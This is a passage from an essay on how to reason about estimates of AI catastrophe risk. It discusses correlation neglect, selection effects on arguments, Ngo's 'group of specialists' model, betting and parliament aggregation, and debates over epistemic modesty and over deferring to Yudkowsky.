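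This common mistake is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as treating agreement between sources as independent confirmation, and cites evidence of it from Enke and Zimmermann, among others. Karnofsky made a similar mistake in his formal framework. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that adding a slight variation of an existing model could change the framework's answer, even if the person adding it had learned little. Karnofsky agreed that the framework wrongly assumed independence and so exaggerated how much each extra model adds.

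Sinick gives the example of an investor who likes a start-up because its sector is growing, his colleagues recommend the sector, the project looks good to him, and impressive people are joining similar companies. A bubble would explain all four observations.

Reassuring evidence about AI could have the same weakness. Economies adapted to earlier technologies, earlier predictions of catastrophe were wrong, today's AI systems have not taken over, and most experts put the risk fairly low. All four may depend on the assumption that superintelligent AI will resemble what came before it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it will be fundamentally different, all four could be misleading for the same reason. The overlap is probably only partial, because an expert who has examined how companies could monitor a powerful AI system isn't just extrapolating from the past. But a cluster thinker still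 has to work out how independent these considerations are before giving each one separate weight.

### Can a cluster thinker lose an argument?

People can easily collect weak arguments for a conclusion they already favour, and having many makes it easy to avoid changing their minds. In the comments on Karnofsky's essay, Helen Toner observed that a cluster thinker who mentions one reason out of many looks very much like someone rationalising, who responds to losing one argument by raising another. Beckstead said he worried about doing this himself. If he has ten arguments for a view and someone refutes one, he can tell himself that nine remain.

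Karnofsky replied that he often mistakes one for the other, in both directions, and gives the person's view intermediate weight until he can tell which it is. Beckstead's remedy is to re-examine the other nine arguments whenever one is badly weakened. Sinick suggests listing weak arguments on both sides before judging either and, when the stakes are high, asking opponents for theirs. He also suggests writing down four to eight things that should be true of the world if a claim is correct before checking any of them, which is harder to cheat at than collecting reasons afterwards. He accepts that hearing mostly one side and overlooking dependence between arguments are serious weaknesses of his approach, and he recommends using it alongside the search for a strong argument.

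Some critics accept cluster thinking for ordinary questions but distrust it when the stakes are enormous. Robert Wiblin imagines a cluster thinker who gives a space charity top marks for importance but still prefers another charity. When astronomers discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought, the verdict doesn't change, because the space charity already has top marks. Wiblin suspects that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking but that its failures are concentrated in the cases that matter most. Human extinction would be one such case. Beckstead similarly wants a method that lets one way of causing a nuclear meltdown outweigh any number of concerns about rudeness or company policy.

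Karnofsky answers that certainty limits an argument's weight but isn't the only thing that determines it. A moderately certain argument can matter a lot if it concerns something very important, and only an extremely uncertain one must carry little weight. He doesn't think the verdict on Wiblin's space charity is necessarily wrong. His reply seems to deal with the meltdown, which engineers understand fairly well. It leaves open whether the argument about superintelligence is moderately or extremely uncertain, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about how much the argument should influence them.

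Weighing many considerations doesn't require anyone to ignore a strong argument. The remaining objection is that ignoring one isn't Bayesian, which is correct, since a single repeatable experiment can overturn a theory that hundreds of observations supported. But the person who ended at 38% did count the argument, and multiplied their odds by 20 because of it. They would have ended at 3% without it, or stayed at 95% if they had left out the five other considerations. Karnofsky's limit would be a mistake if people knew that an argument's likelihood ratio was 20, but they have to estimate it, and a persuasive argument may seem stronger than it is partly because of how it reached them.

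### How a strong argument reaches its audience

Suppose that an attempt to write a persuasive case succeeds 60% of the time if the conclusion is true and 3% of the time if it is false. If only one person tried, a persuasive essay has a likelihood ratio of 20. But suppose that fifty people tried independently, and readers would have heard about any success but not about the failures. The chance of at least one success is then almost 100% if the conclusion is true and 78% if it is false, so the existence of a persuasive essay has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. A reader who can check the reasoning may learn more than this, but someone who knows only that an essay is persuasive also needs to know how many others its authors and their rivals tried to write.

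Readers also select themselves after an argument is published. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell's account of how people investigate surprising claims. They hear a first round of arguments, and those who find it unconvincing leave. The others hear replies to common objections, and more of them leave. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the conclusion, whether or not it is true, because most of the people who doubted it left before hearing them all.

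Trammell thinks the effect is more troubling when a case has many plausible steps. Suppose there are ten, and 80% of the people who hear each step accept it. Out of 1,000 people, about 107 will accept the whole case. The other 893 each left at a step that most people who heard it found convincing, so the believers can honestly report that every sceptic's objection seems wrong to most people who have considered it, even though nearly 90% of people reject the case somewhere. *In group “consensus” could just be selection effects* applies a similar worry to AI risk, where the arguments are mostly qualitative and therefore hard to check.

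One reader, Raemon, replied that over about four years he had read critics' responses to the case for AI risk and found that many didn't seem to understand its main points, which made him take their opinions less seriously. Noosphere89 agreed that bad replies are some evidence for an argument, but thought that a strong selection effect limits how much we can learn from them, because the most capable potential critics may have lost interest before writing anything.

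Some risks also remain worrying because nobody can analyse them well. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, suggests that people might reasonably give many newly proposed threats to humanity's survival about a 10% chance of leading to disaster by default. If they could study each threat properly, they would become less worried about it roughly nine times out of ten. Climate scientists have tested models and records of past temperature changes, but people studying misaligned AI have to rely on loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of systems that may be very different from future ones, so their worry persists. Garfinkel doesn't consider this irrational, because greater clarity might also have made them much more worried. Still, since worry can persist for lack of good analysis, the survival of the argument about misaligned AI is weak evidence that it has passed difficult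 tests.

Selection effects can also hide arguments for doom. Yudkowsky may not be the only person who keeps ideas about AGI private because they are dangerous, and *Some biases and selection effects in AI risk discourse* warns that people who rely on others' opinions hear only the arguments that seemed safe to share. They may therefore underestimate the danger. This possibility deserves only a little weight, because outsiders can't tell how many such arguments exist or whether they are good.

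Yudkowsky illustrates the general problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a salesman who wants a customer to buy a closed box that may contain a diamond. The salesman must tell the truth, but he chooses which facts to mention. He mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, and leaves out whatever would lower the price. A customer who can't inspect the box has to consider which other facts the salesman would have mentioned if they were true.

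A weak argument can count against its own conclusion. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* shows this with a statistical model in which each argument is a data point and someone has withheld some of the data. If an advocate could have chosen any argument and chose a weak one, the listener can infer that there was nothing better. The same inference applies to an AI company's employee whose only reassurance is that past predictions failed, and to someone who expects AI doom and whose best evidence is an analogy with sugar.

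## Treating one mind as a group of specialists

A person who limits the influence of each perspective, as Karnofsky recommends, still has to decide how to handle disagreements between them. In June 2024, Ngo proposed handling them as a sensible group of people would. He wrote this in *ricraz's shortform*, his thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong. Several readers replied, and most disagreed with part of it.

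### One number for many opinions

Ngo's guiding principle is that if a way of thinking doesn't make sense for a group, it probably doesn't make sense for an individual either. Suppose ten people disagree about a claim and someone asks for the group's credence. They could average their credences, but that loses a lot of information. They could also set up a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. But the price would also depend on how each person bets. The group might still settle on a number to help with planning, but Ngo calls such a number "only a lossy summary of many different beliefs and models".

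The summary doesn't show whether the members agree. Suppose everyone in one group gives a claim 50% because it is about a coin toss. In another group, half the members are almost certain the claim is true and half are almost certain it is false. Both groups report 50%, but the second should expect to change its number a great deal once it finds out which half knows the subject.

Ngo thinks an individual's credence is a summary of the same kind. Someone who has studied several subjects and learned several styles of reasoning has several models of the world, and Ngo suggests treating each one as a subagent, or specialist. The specialist who thinks about AI from first principles may become almost certain of doom. The others need not agree, just as people in a room wouldn't make one person dictator for being an unusually confident expert. An economics specialist might stay sceptical until the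 AI specialist restates its case to fit what economists know, or produces evidence an economist can judge. Ngo's example of such evidence is an advance prediction, a checkable claim made before anyone knows the outcome.

Ngo had pressed Yudkowsky for advance predictions in their debate, and he thinks Yudkowsky missed why they matter. A highly opinionated specialist should win the trust of the others "rather than just seizing power". Ngo compares a person who wants a single, fully consistent model of the world to a country that tries to make everyone accept one ideology. Even if the ideology is broadly correct, the country loses useful habits and intuitions by putting conformity first. Likewise, someone who reinterprets everything they know about companies and governments to fit a theory of superintelligence could get worse at predicting what those institutions will do next year, even if the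 theory is right.

### The dispute about Bayesian reasoning

Ngo opens his comment by claiming that many rationalists, the people on LessWrong and similar forums who try to improve their reasoning, have strong views about AI partly because they are wrong about how to form beliefs. He blames Bayesianism, the view that a rational person must have a credence in every claim and revise it using likelihood ratios.

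Ngo had made a longer case in *Against strong bayesianism*. He objects to the idea that people should try to resemble an ideal Bayesian reasoner, though not to Bayesian statistics. His reason is that such a reasoner would have to consider every way the universe could be and work out how each version would unfold up to the latest observation. He compares this to Blockhead, an imaginary AI described by the philosopher Ned Block that consists only of a gigantic table of inputs and responses. A large enough table could behave like a perfect superintelligence for a million years, but studying it would teach us very little about thinking.

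Ngo also wrote a dialogue in which Alice tries to become more like the ideal reasoner while Bob, who recommended it, keeps discouraging her attempts. He tells her not to consider every far-fetched hypothesis, describe entire universes, or calculate her credences to many decimal places, but he does want her to make predictions and test them. An ideal Bayesian would gain nothing from predicting in advance, since it could update just as well afterwards, but people are good at explaining away results they have already seen.

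One reader replied that an unreachable ideal can still be useful. Someone who knows the equations for a perfectly efficient engine may be able to work out what is wrong with a real one, even though the equations alone don't improve it. Another reader had found an example at work, in a large corporation's spelling and grammar checker. The checker combined a prior probability with evidence, but its code was scattered over many files and nobody remembered that it did this. The reader reconstructed the mathematics and noticed two exponents that differed for no good reason. Engineers had chosen them because they fitted the data best, but some of the test data was also in the training data. Correcting this improved the checker quite a bit.

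Bayesianism also doesn't fully explain why people hold strong views about AI. Another reader pointed out that the AI researcher Nora Belrose is firmly Bayesian and an optimist. Bayesian arithmetic can lead to either view, since the result also depends on the starting credence. Ngo expects a better theory to differ from Bayesianism only subtly, as relativity differed from Newton's physics, although he thinks the consequences would be far-reaching. People can therefore accept his idea of the mind as a group of specialists without rejecting likelihood ratios, and a Bayesian may find it a useful reminder that any one model could be wrong.

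### Is 90% doom a bolder claim than 90% survival?

Ngo has often told people that current knowledge can't justify a P(doom) above 90%. They tend to reply that he is applying a double standard, because he doesn't object when someone claims a 90% chance of survival. On their view, the two positions differ only in which outcome they treat as the default.

Ngo answers that there isn't a single default. Each specialist has its own base rate, the probability it starts from before looking at the details. Most disciplines and styles of reasoning don't lead to a prediction of doom. Listening to them lowers P(doom), so a person has to overrule far more specialists to reach 90% doom than to reach 90% survival.

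Averaging is a crude way to combine specialists, but it shows the size of the effect. Suppose ten specialists have equal weight, and the AI specialist puts the probability of doom at 95% while the other nine put it at 5%. The average is 14%. For the overall average to reach 90%, the other nine would have to average about 89%.

One reader asked why, if using more frames always lowers the estimated risk of doom, the same reasoning doesn't favour 1% over 10%, then 0.1% over 1%, and so on down to zero. Ngo replied that he was explaining why the symmetry fails, not what estimate anyone should reach. The reader accepted this but doubted that the asymmetry was large, because people who share many perspectives, such as the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, have very different views of the danger. If economists disagree this much, it isn't obvious what base rate an economics specialist should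 contribute.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, rejected the premise because most disciplines make no clear prediction about humanity's long-run future, and "Silence is not anything like “50%”." Most disciplines also don't predict that metal will spark in a microwave oven, but he still knows it will. He thinks only the applicable perspectives count, and that very few apply to the fate of humanity.

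Habryka's objection matters because a discipline that predicts survival and a discipline that predicts nothing both fail to predict doom. A specialist with nothing to say about a claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds where they were. In the example above, the average depends heavily on how many of the nine specialists are silent:

| Specialists who put doom at 5% | Silent specialists | Average of those with an opinion, including the AI specialist |
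|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 14% |
| 4 | 5 | 23% |
| 2 | 7 | 35% |
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 0 | 9 | 95% |

Some specialists who seem silent have made an implicit prediction. An economist who expects steady growth for fifty years also expects there to be people in fifty years. But if the economist assumed that nothing like superintelligence would appear, the forecast is weak evidence about what would happen if it did. Habryka is right that a reasoner shouldn't count such a forecast as a vote for survival.

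His microwave example helps Ngo in another way, though. A physicist who predicts that a fork will spark in a microwave can convince every other specialist in a few seconds by putting one in. They accept the physicist's authority on this question because anyone can repeat the demonstration. Ngo is asking the AI specialist for something similar, and a long argument that the others can't check isn't a good substitute.

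### Who decides which specialists are relevant?

Joe Collman, who works on AI safety, agreed with Ngo that people should look for a range of perspectives. But he argued that they can judge a perspective's relevance only by examining the details of the problem. Superintelligence would differ from anything people have dealt with before, and looking at other unprecedented situations doesn't help much, because it matters how each one was unprecedented. The usual ways of judging relevance were developed for familiar problems, so they may fail here too.

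Collman suggests first trying to understand the other perspective, then asking how much detail you would have to ignore before it became a reasonable description of the problem as you see it. The next step is to look for the smallest change to your own model that would let you ignore less, and to estimate the probability that the changed model is correct.

For example, an economist might treat AI as a cheap new input to production, like electricity. This seems reasonable as a broad description, but it leaves out whether the AI has goals of its own, which is what the dispute is about. The smallest added assumption that would make the model usable might be that companies can always switch their AI systems off. Someone who thinks this assumption is 30% likely to hold should give the economist's forecast about 30% of the weight and use another model for the rest.

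When Collman does this, he usually has to ignore so much that the other perspective adds little, and his P(doom) hardly changes. He finds other perspectives more useful for judging smaller parts of the problem. An economist may have no opinion on whether humanity will survive but a lot to say about whether a much stronger party would still want to trade with people. Someone who has defended computer networks can say something about how easily an AI system could escape from one.

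This is sensible, but it lets the AI specialist decide who may contradict it. If its model of superintelligence is wrong, it could dismiss a relevant perspective for a reason that seems good within the model. Collman sees some of this danger, since he says people should allow for error in the model they use to judge relevance. They could also reverse his procedure by asking the economist what the AI specialist's argument leaves out.

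Another reader, Max H, liked the idea of specialists but came to the opposite conclusion about AI. He finds Yudkowsky's arguments compelling largely because they fit what he knows about economics, biology, engineering and philosophy, so his specialists in those subjects already agree with them. He thinks many of the sceptics are the ones with a dictator, because they give too much weight to their specialist in today's machine learning.

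Max H also pointed out that the method needs a rule for weighting specialists, because otherwise anyone can change the answer by inventing more of them. Someone who splits economics into labour economics, trade and economic history gets three sceptical specialists instead of one without learning anything new. Cotton-Barratt had found the same problem in Karnofsky's formal framework. Max H suggested that specialists who perform badly should lose influence, but he didn't accept that public predictions are the only way to perform well.

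### Letting the specialists bet

One way to weight specialists is to have them bet against each other. Suppose three specialists have one coin each and give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Each splits its coin according to its probabilities, so the specialist at 0.9 stakes nine-tenths of its coin on the event and one-tenth against it. All the stakes go into a pot, which the specialists then share in proportion to how much each staked on the actual outcome.

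If the event happens, the winning stakes are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.6. The specialists' new shares of the wealth are:

0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 56%   0.5 ÷ 1.6 = 31%   0.2 ÷ 1.6 = 13%

If the event doesn't happen, the winning stakes are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, and the shares become 7%, 36% and 57%. Each specialist's share of the wealth then determines how much their probability counts in the group's average. Before the bet, that average was 53%. If the event happens and the specialists give the same probabilities for another event, the average is 69%, because the one who gave the highest probability now has more influence.

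This is Bayes' rule in another form. A specialist's share of the wealth works like a credence that the specialist is the one to trust. Each result multiplies that share by the probability the specialist gave to what happened, and the shares are then rescaled to total 100%. The rule also penalizes overconfidence, because a specialist that bets nothing on something that then happens loses all its money permanently.

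The mathematician Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed a much more general version of this idea. In Garrabrant induction, also called logical induction, the bettors are computer programs that trade on mathematical statements nobody has yet proved or disproved. The prices adjust so that no program within certain computing limits can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices become reliable in the long run, but the theory doesn't specify how long this takes, so it offers little reassurance about an event that can happen only once. Ngo describes his view as broadly in line with this work by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, another researcher on idealised reasoning, but he doesn't claim that his conclusions about AI follow from it.

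A specialist who makes no bets that pay out soon neither gains nor loses influence. Suppose a fourth specialist joins the other three with one coin and a theory only about what happens after superintelligence arrives. It has no opinion about the event, so it keeps its coin out of the pot. It holds a quarter of the wealth before and after the bet, whatever happens. If the rules forced it to bet, it could copy the group's 53% and get the same result.

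A specialist built on Yudkowsky's theory would be in roughly this position, since it would have few predictions to bet on before AGI. Its share of the wealth would stay where it started, so betting would give sceptics no reason to reduce its influence and believers no reason to increase it. They could keep disagreeing about how many coins it should have started with, which is the same as disagreeing about the prior credence to give the theory.

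Another difficulty is that a specialist who is good at forecasting next quarter's inflation would become rich and then dominate the group's opinion about superintelligence, which it may know nothing about. The specialists could prevent this by keeping a separate account for each subject. But no bet about superintelligence has paid out, so every account for that subject would still hold its starting balance. Predictions about today's AI systems help only if the specialists agree beforehand that success on them is relevant to superintelligence.

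Ngo had also sketched a larger system in which traders inside one mind earn money by predicting what the mind will observe and by taking actions that turn out well. They spend it on control of the mind's next actions, on votes about which outcomes are valuable, and on the computation they need. Readers pointed out that a trader could cheat, for example by creating chaos that only it could predict, or by using its wealth to reward some easy task and then collecting the reward indefinitely. Ngo replied that something like this happens to people who join cults and then look for evidence that the cult is right. He thought competition would limit the problem, because other traders would notice the easy money and bid up the price of control. One reader thought this wouldn't be enough and suggested occasionally giving money to traders at random.

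A specialist in AI doom could benefit from the same kind of feedback. If it chose what a person read and whom they talked to, most of what the person came across would confirm its expectations. The same could happen with a specialist that considered the danger absurd. Spending some time on books and people that neither specialist would have picked would be the equivalent of giving money to traders at random.

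### Seats in a parliament

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about rationality, doubted that groups were a good model to copy. He thought most people, including elites, can't understand many important considerations about advanced AI or can't be persuaded to pay attention to them. He didn't see how humanity could get through the transition to advanced AI without losing most of what it might have achieved, and he knew of no theory of group rationality that says this is fine. He recognised that Ngo might mean how groups ought to reason, but he didn't know of a good theory of that either.

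His other objection was that advance predictions can't settle every question. Moral philosophy is about what people ought to do, so a moral specialist has nothing to bet on. Under the betting rule, it would keep its starting weight forever, no matter how good or bad its reasoning was.

Philosophers have used an imaginary parliament to deal with this problem. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord set out a version in 2021 for people who aren't sure which moral theory is correct. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

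Suppose someone has 60% credence in a theory that requires doing as much good as possible and 40% in one that puts keeping promises first. Under majority rule, the larger group of delegates would win every vote and the smaller group would have no influence. Newberry and Ord favour a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Either group could lose the lottery, so both have a reason to make a deal beforehand. The larger group may care a great deal about a donation to charity and very little about one inconvenient promise, while the smaller group has the opposite priorities. They can agree to make the donation and keep the promise, and if all the delegates vote for this, it is certain to win.

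In his essays on what he calls geometric rationality, Garrabrant gets a similar effect by multiplying the benefits to each party instead of adding them. Suppose one plan is worth 10 to the AI specialist and nothing to the economist, and a compromise is worth 4 to each. The first plan wins by 10 to 8 if the benefits are added, but the compromise wins by 16 to 0 if they are multiplied. An option that leaves any party with nothing scores zero, so no party can get its way just by claiming that an enormous amount is at stake.

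In a parliament about AI, a specialist in AI doom with a fifth of the seats could win strict safety tests for new systems, because it would give up almost anything else to get them and the other specialists might not mind the tests much. The parliament could reach this decision without agreeing on a P(doom). But someone still has to allocate the seats. Newberry and Ord allocate them by credence, and the right credence is what people in a dispute about AI are trying to work out. A parliament is therefore more useful for making a decision when opinions are divided than for finding out which opinion is true.

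### How many opinions does one person have?

The specialists in economics, biology, engineering and philosophy in Max H's head all agree with Yudkowsky. Their agreement is less impressive than that of four human experts who had reached the same conclusion separately, because they have all read the same essays about AI and one person decided what each had learned from their field. The same is true of a sceptic whose specialists all find the danger exaggerated.

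Psychologists have measured something close to this by asking people the same question twice. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler published an experiment in 2008 in which people answered questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. Some had to give a second, different answer immediately, and others three weeks later. In both cases the average of a person's two answers was more accurate than either answer alone. An immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking someone else, and a delayed one gave about a third. The delay probably helped because people had partly forgotten their first answer and approached the question afresh.

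In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tried to get the same benefit without the wait. They asked people for the dates of historical events, then told some of them to assume their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and use those reasons to come up with a second answer. Averaging the two answers helped these people more than it helped those who just guessed again, although averaging with another person's answer would have helped them even more. This is the experiment most like Ngo's proposal, because people had to approach the question with different assumptions.

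Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem tested the idea on a much larger scale in 2018, using about 1.2 million guesses from three competitions with prizes. Averaging one person's guesses improved accuracy, and it worked better when more time had passed between the guesses. But the average of many guesses from one person was barely better than the average of two guesses from different people.

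Simple statistics show how this can happen. Suppose that every guess has the same typical squared error, and that the errors in any two guesses by the same person have a correlation of *r*. The squared error of the average of *n* guesses, as a fraction of the error of one guess, is:

*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*

If *r* is 0.5, two guesses reduce the squared error to 75% of its original size, ten reduce it to 55%, and no number of guesses can reduce it below 50%. Two people with independent errors would reduce it to 50%, and ten would reduce it to 10%. Adding another specialist within the same mind soon stops helping much because all of the specialists share the remaining error.

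These experiments used questions about quantities that someone could look up or count, and most of the participants hadn't studied several disciplines. A person who has spent years in both economics and computer science might gain more from disagreeing with themselves than someone guessing about airports. But nobody tells people the right answer about superintelligence, so an error shared by their imagined specialists could go uncorrected for life. The results are a good reason to consult an actual economist before relying on one's own economic reasoning, especially when that reasoning supports everything else one believes.

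Some AI systems may also reason better by simulating several points of view. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) looks at models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The paper attributes their better reasoning partly to something like a conversation within the chain, in which perspectives with different personalities and expertise debate each other, and suggests that the models may check their work and backtrack from mistakes this way. This gives some support to the idea that one system can gain from arguing with itself, but all the perspectives come from a single model, so they could share its errors, much as one person's guesses do.

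### Are the specialists real?

In his comment, Ngo asks people only to think of themselves as containing specialists, as a way to reason about disagreement. He goes further in *Coalitional agency*, describing an agent's goals as the result of bargaining among its subagents. On this account, a fairly stupid subagent can keep its influence while others become highly intelligent, because it secured that influence earlier. Ngo says his own childhood goals still affect his behavior. He calls this picture "still fairly nascent" and doesn't fully defend its assumptions.

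One critic of the larger theory compared a mind to a Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms with separate jobs. The organisms work together so closely that an observer can predict the colony's behavior without considering its parts. The critic expects natural selection or training to turn most subagents into such parts, with no goals of their own to bargain over. People who use subagents to understand their own feelings have run into a similar problem. They can mistake a mental habit for a strategy when it is only a simple association, and trying to negotiate with it may make it harder to change.

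Ngo accepts that the difference would disappear in an agent that was good enough at planning. Stockfish makes moves that violate ordinary intuitions about chess because it has calculated far enough ahead to know that they work. Nobody can calculate the consequences of superintelligence that well. In an agent without that ability, Ngo wants a specialist to be able to object to a clever plan when its experience suggests the plan will fail, even if it can't find the mistake.

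That use of specialists assumes nothing about how the brain works except that people know things they can't express in the argument's terms. Anyone who has turned down a persuasive salesman and later been glad of it has had such knowledge. The critic of the larger theory still doesn't think that minds are coalitions, but he has become less sure that Bayesianism is a complete account of intelligence, and now regards it as one unusually principled way of combining expert advice.

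## Deferring to one expert or to many

Specialists you imagine share your mistakes, so it may be better to ask real people and move towards what they believe. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) takes this idea further than most people would. Gregory Lewis, who was studying catastrophic biological risks at the time, argues that your own view should count no more than that of one other person who is equally good at judging the question. Since there are many such people on most questions, he concludes that your own view should hardly count at all.

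### Splitting the difference

Lewis imagines Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they know about the one in front of them. Adam is 80% sure it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver, an outsider who knows only these figures and that the two are equally reliable, would do best to say 60%. Over ten thousand such arguments, averaging their figures would give him a smaller error than siding with either of them. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too.

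This is also his answer to the complaint that modesty discards information. Adam's 80% already takes into account what he knows about the leaves and bark. If he moves to 60% and then nudges it back up because the leaves look convincing, he counts the leaves twice.

Philosophers had been debating similar cases for years. In David Christensen's 2007 example, friends split a restaurant bill. One calculates in her head that each owes $43 and another gets $45, though the two are usually right equally often. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident in their answers, and that neither can use the disputed calculation as evidence that the other made the mistake.

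The philosopher Adam Elga showed that people who favour their own judgement over an equal's can come to think they are better without any evidence. Suppose two friends judge close horse races by eye and start out thinking they are equally good at it. If one gives himself a 70% chance of being right whenever they disagree, then after a hundred disagreements he will think he was right about seventy times. He will conclude that he is a much better judge, although he has never checked a result.

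Thomas Kelly objects that this leaves out the quality of the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 20%. One person reasons correctly and says 20%, while an equally able person makes a mistake and says 80%. If both move to 50%, they end up equally far from the right answer, even though one of them had reasoned correctly. Kelly agrees that other people's opinions count, but he thinks someone who judged the evidence correctly should move less.

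That seems right in principle, but the person who made the mistake also feels that he judged correctly. Kelly's rule is easiest to use when both sides accept some way of checking. If one of Christensen's friends had said each person owed $450, the others could have ignored her because that was more than the whole bill. Some people dismiss the claim that AI will kill everyone as if it were the $450 share, but they have nothing like the bill total to compare it with, so their sense that it's absurd isn't a check of this kind.

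Yudkowsky and his critics could both follow Elga's rule faithfully and hardly change their views about AI. Elga accepts that people who disagree about abortion also disagree about so many connected questions that neither side considers the other equally reliable in the first place. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree in the same way about evolution, brains, economics and how much to trust theory.

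### Can anyone defy a consensus?

Ngo saw a problem with strict symmetry years before he suggested treating the mind as a group of specialists. In his 2017 blog post *Epistemic modesty*, he supposes that someone who is 80% confident in a claim meets an equal who is 20% confident, and both move to 50%. He argues that if one dissenter can shift any belief this far, the opinions of billions of people must be overwhelming, and "no rational person could ever defy a consensus".

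Ngo also couldn't see where the adjustments would stop. A person who allows for errors in their way of reasoning ends up with a slightly less confident one. That might contain errors too, so they should allow for those, and so on until they believe hardly anything. He thought people might escape this by assigning a small probability to their whole way of reasoning being wrong, but he didn't know whether anyone could do so consistently.

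Lewis largely accepts the conclusion that Ngo found absurd. He thinks people should nearly always believe what the relevant experts believe, and have little confidence in any answer when the experts are divided. A beginner in economics may think there is a decisive argument against the minimum wage, because employers will dismiss anyone whose work is worth less than the minimum. Economists know this argument and still disagree about the minimum wage, so the beginner is probably missing something. Calling the economists biased doesn't help unless the beginner is less biased and can also make up for knowing less.

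But people can follow the consensus and still investigate the alternatives. Lewis separates a credence "by my lights" from a credence that takes everyone else's views into account. An economist can conclude by her own lights that most of her profession is wrong and spend her career arguing for this, while accepting that the majority is more likely to be right. Lewis also says that someone who finds a new argument should adopt the credence they expect the experts to have after hearing it. They can test that expectation by publishing the argument. If the experts barely change their views, the argument was probably weaker than it seemed.

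Deference gives some opinions too much weight when people report only their adjusted credences. Suppose Beatrice moves from 40% to 60% after hearing Adam's 80%, and then Charlie, whose own view is 40%, asks them both. The average of the three original views is 53%, but Charlie averages the 80% and 60% he hears with his own 40% and gets 60%, counting Adam's opinion one and a half times.

One reader of *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight one after another, each partly copying the average of the guesses so far. The more they copied, the more slowly the average approached the true weight. If ten people do this, and everyone after the first guesses halfway between their own estimate and the average so far, their final average is only about as accurate as that of six people who guessed alone.

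Lewis therefore recommends that people publish the figure they reach by their own reasoning. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes another figure, which allows for possible flaws in a person's own model but not yet for anyone else's opinion. People who announce a P(doom) rarely say which figure they mean. If some of them have already moved towards their colleagues' views, averaging their answers counts those views more than once.

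### Should Yudkowsky's opinion get extra weight?

People who find the argument about superintelligence hard to judge often defer to Yudkowsky, because he has probably spent more time on it than anyone else. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-middle single digits, in percent, and describes Yudkowsky's estimate as virtually 100%.

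Garfinkel's clearest examples are old. In 1999, at about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

Three other examples are harder to judge. Garfinkel thinks that in a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky was far too confident that a small team with little computing power would cause a sudden leap in AI. Yudkowsky recalls that by the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, which Garfinkel considers too high given that the arguments still relied on such a leap. In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky gave a central place to arguments from expected utility theory, and Garfinkel doubts that they reveal much about how real AI systems will behave. Finally, Garfinkel complains that Yudkowsky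 has never publicly taken this record into account.

Garfinkel himself called these examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller list would look better. Habryka objected that he could write an even more damaging list about any other central figure in effective altruism, a movement many of the essay's readers belonged to. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person, and he had described the forecast about his team's AI as "only a guess". Habryka thinks that Yudkowsky was about right on the three disputed points, and that it's unfair to expect him to admit mistakes he doesn't believe he made. Another reader replied that a forecast is still part of someone's record after they disown it.

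A list of failures can't show how often someone is wrong. The list would be more informative if it contained the predictions that mattered most to Yudkowsky at the time. Garfinkel first planned to claim that a dramatic, overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career, but he dropped the claim because he wasn't sure he could defend it. The nanotechnology forecast does fit the claim, since it was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI and closely resembles what Yudkowsky now believes about AI, but it is only one forecast, which he made when he was twenty.

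Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or presented the essay as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also regretted not explaining how he had chosen the examples. He said he might have left out the one about expected utility theory, because Habryka and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had pointed out a more favourable interpretation. But he still thought Yudkowsky's record showed a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

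### Original thinkers and reliable forecasters

Ngo strongly disliked the essay. He argues that someone who never says anything new will have few failures to list, and he expects a mixed record from anyone working on a subject that hardly anyone else has studied. He would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone's.

Garfinkel replied that Yudkowsky could be an unusually innovative thinker without his credences deserving unusual weight. The first person to take a theory seriously may not be the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers can become attached to their theories, and some are early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it. People who doubted a theory and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds.

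Lewis had similarly compared people with a reputation for being right when the experts are wrong to venture capitalists. Their bold guesses succeed more often than chance but still fail most of the time. When one of them attacks a consensus, people should look into it and become a little less confident in the consensus, without abandoning it. This seems a sensible way to treat Yudkowsky. His interest in an argument is a good reason to read it, but someone choosing between a P(doom) of 5% and 99% needs a forecaster whose probabilities have proved accurate.

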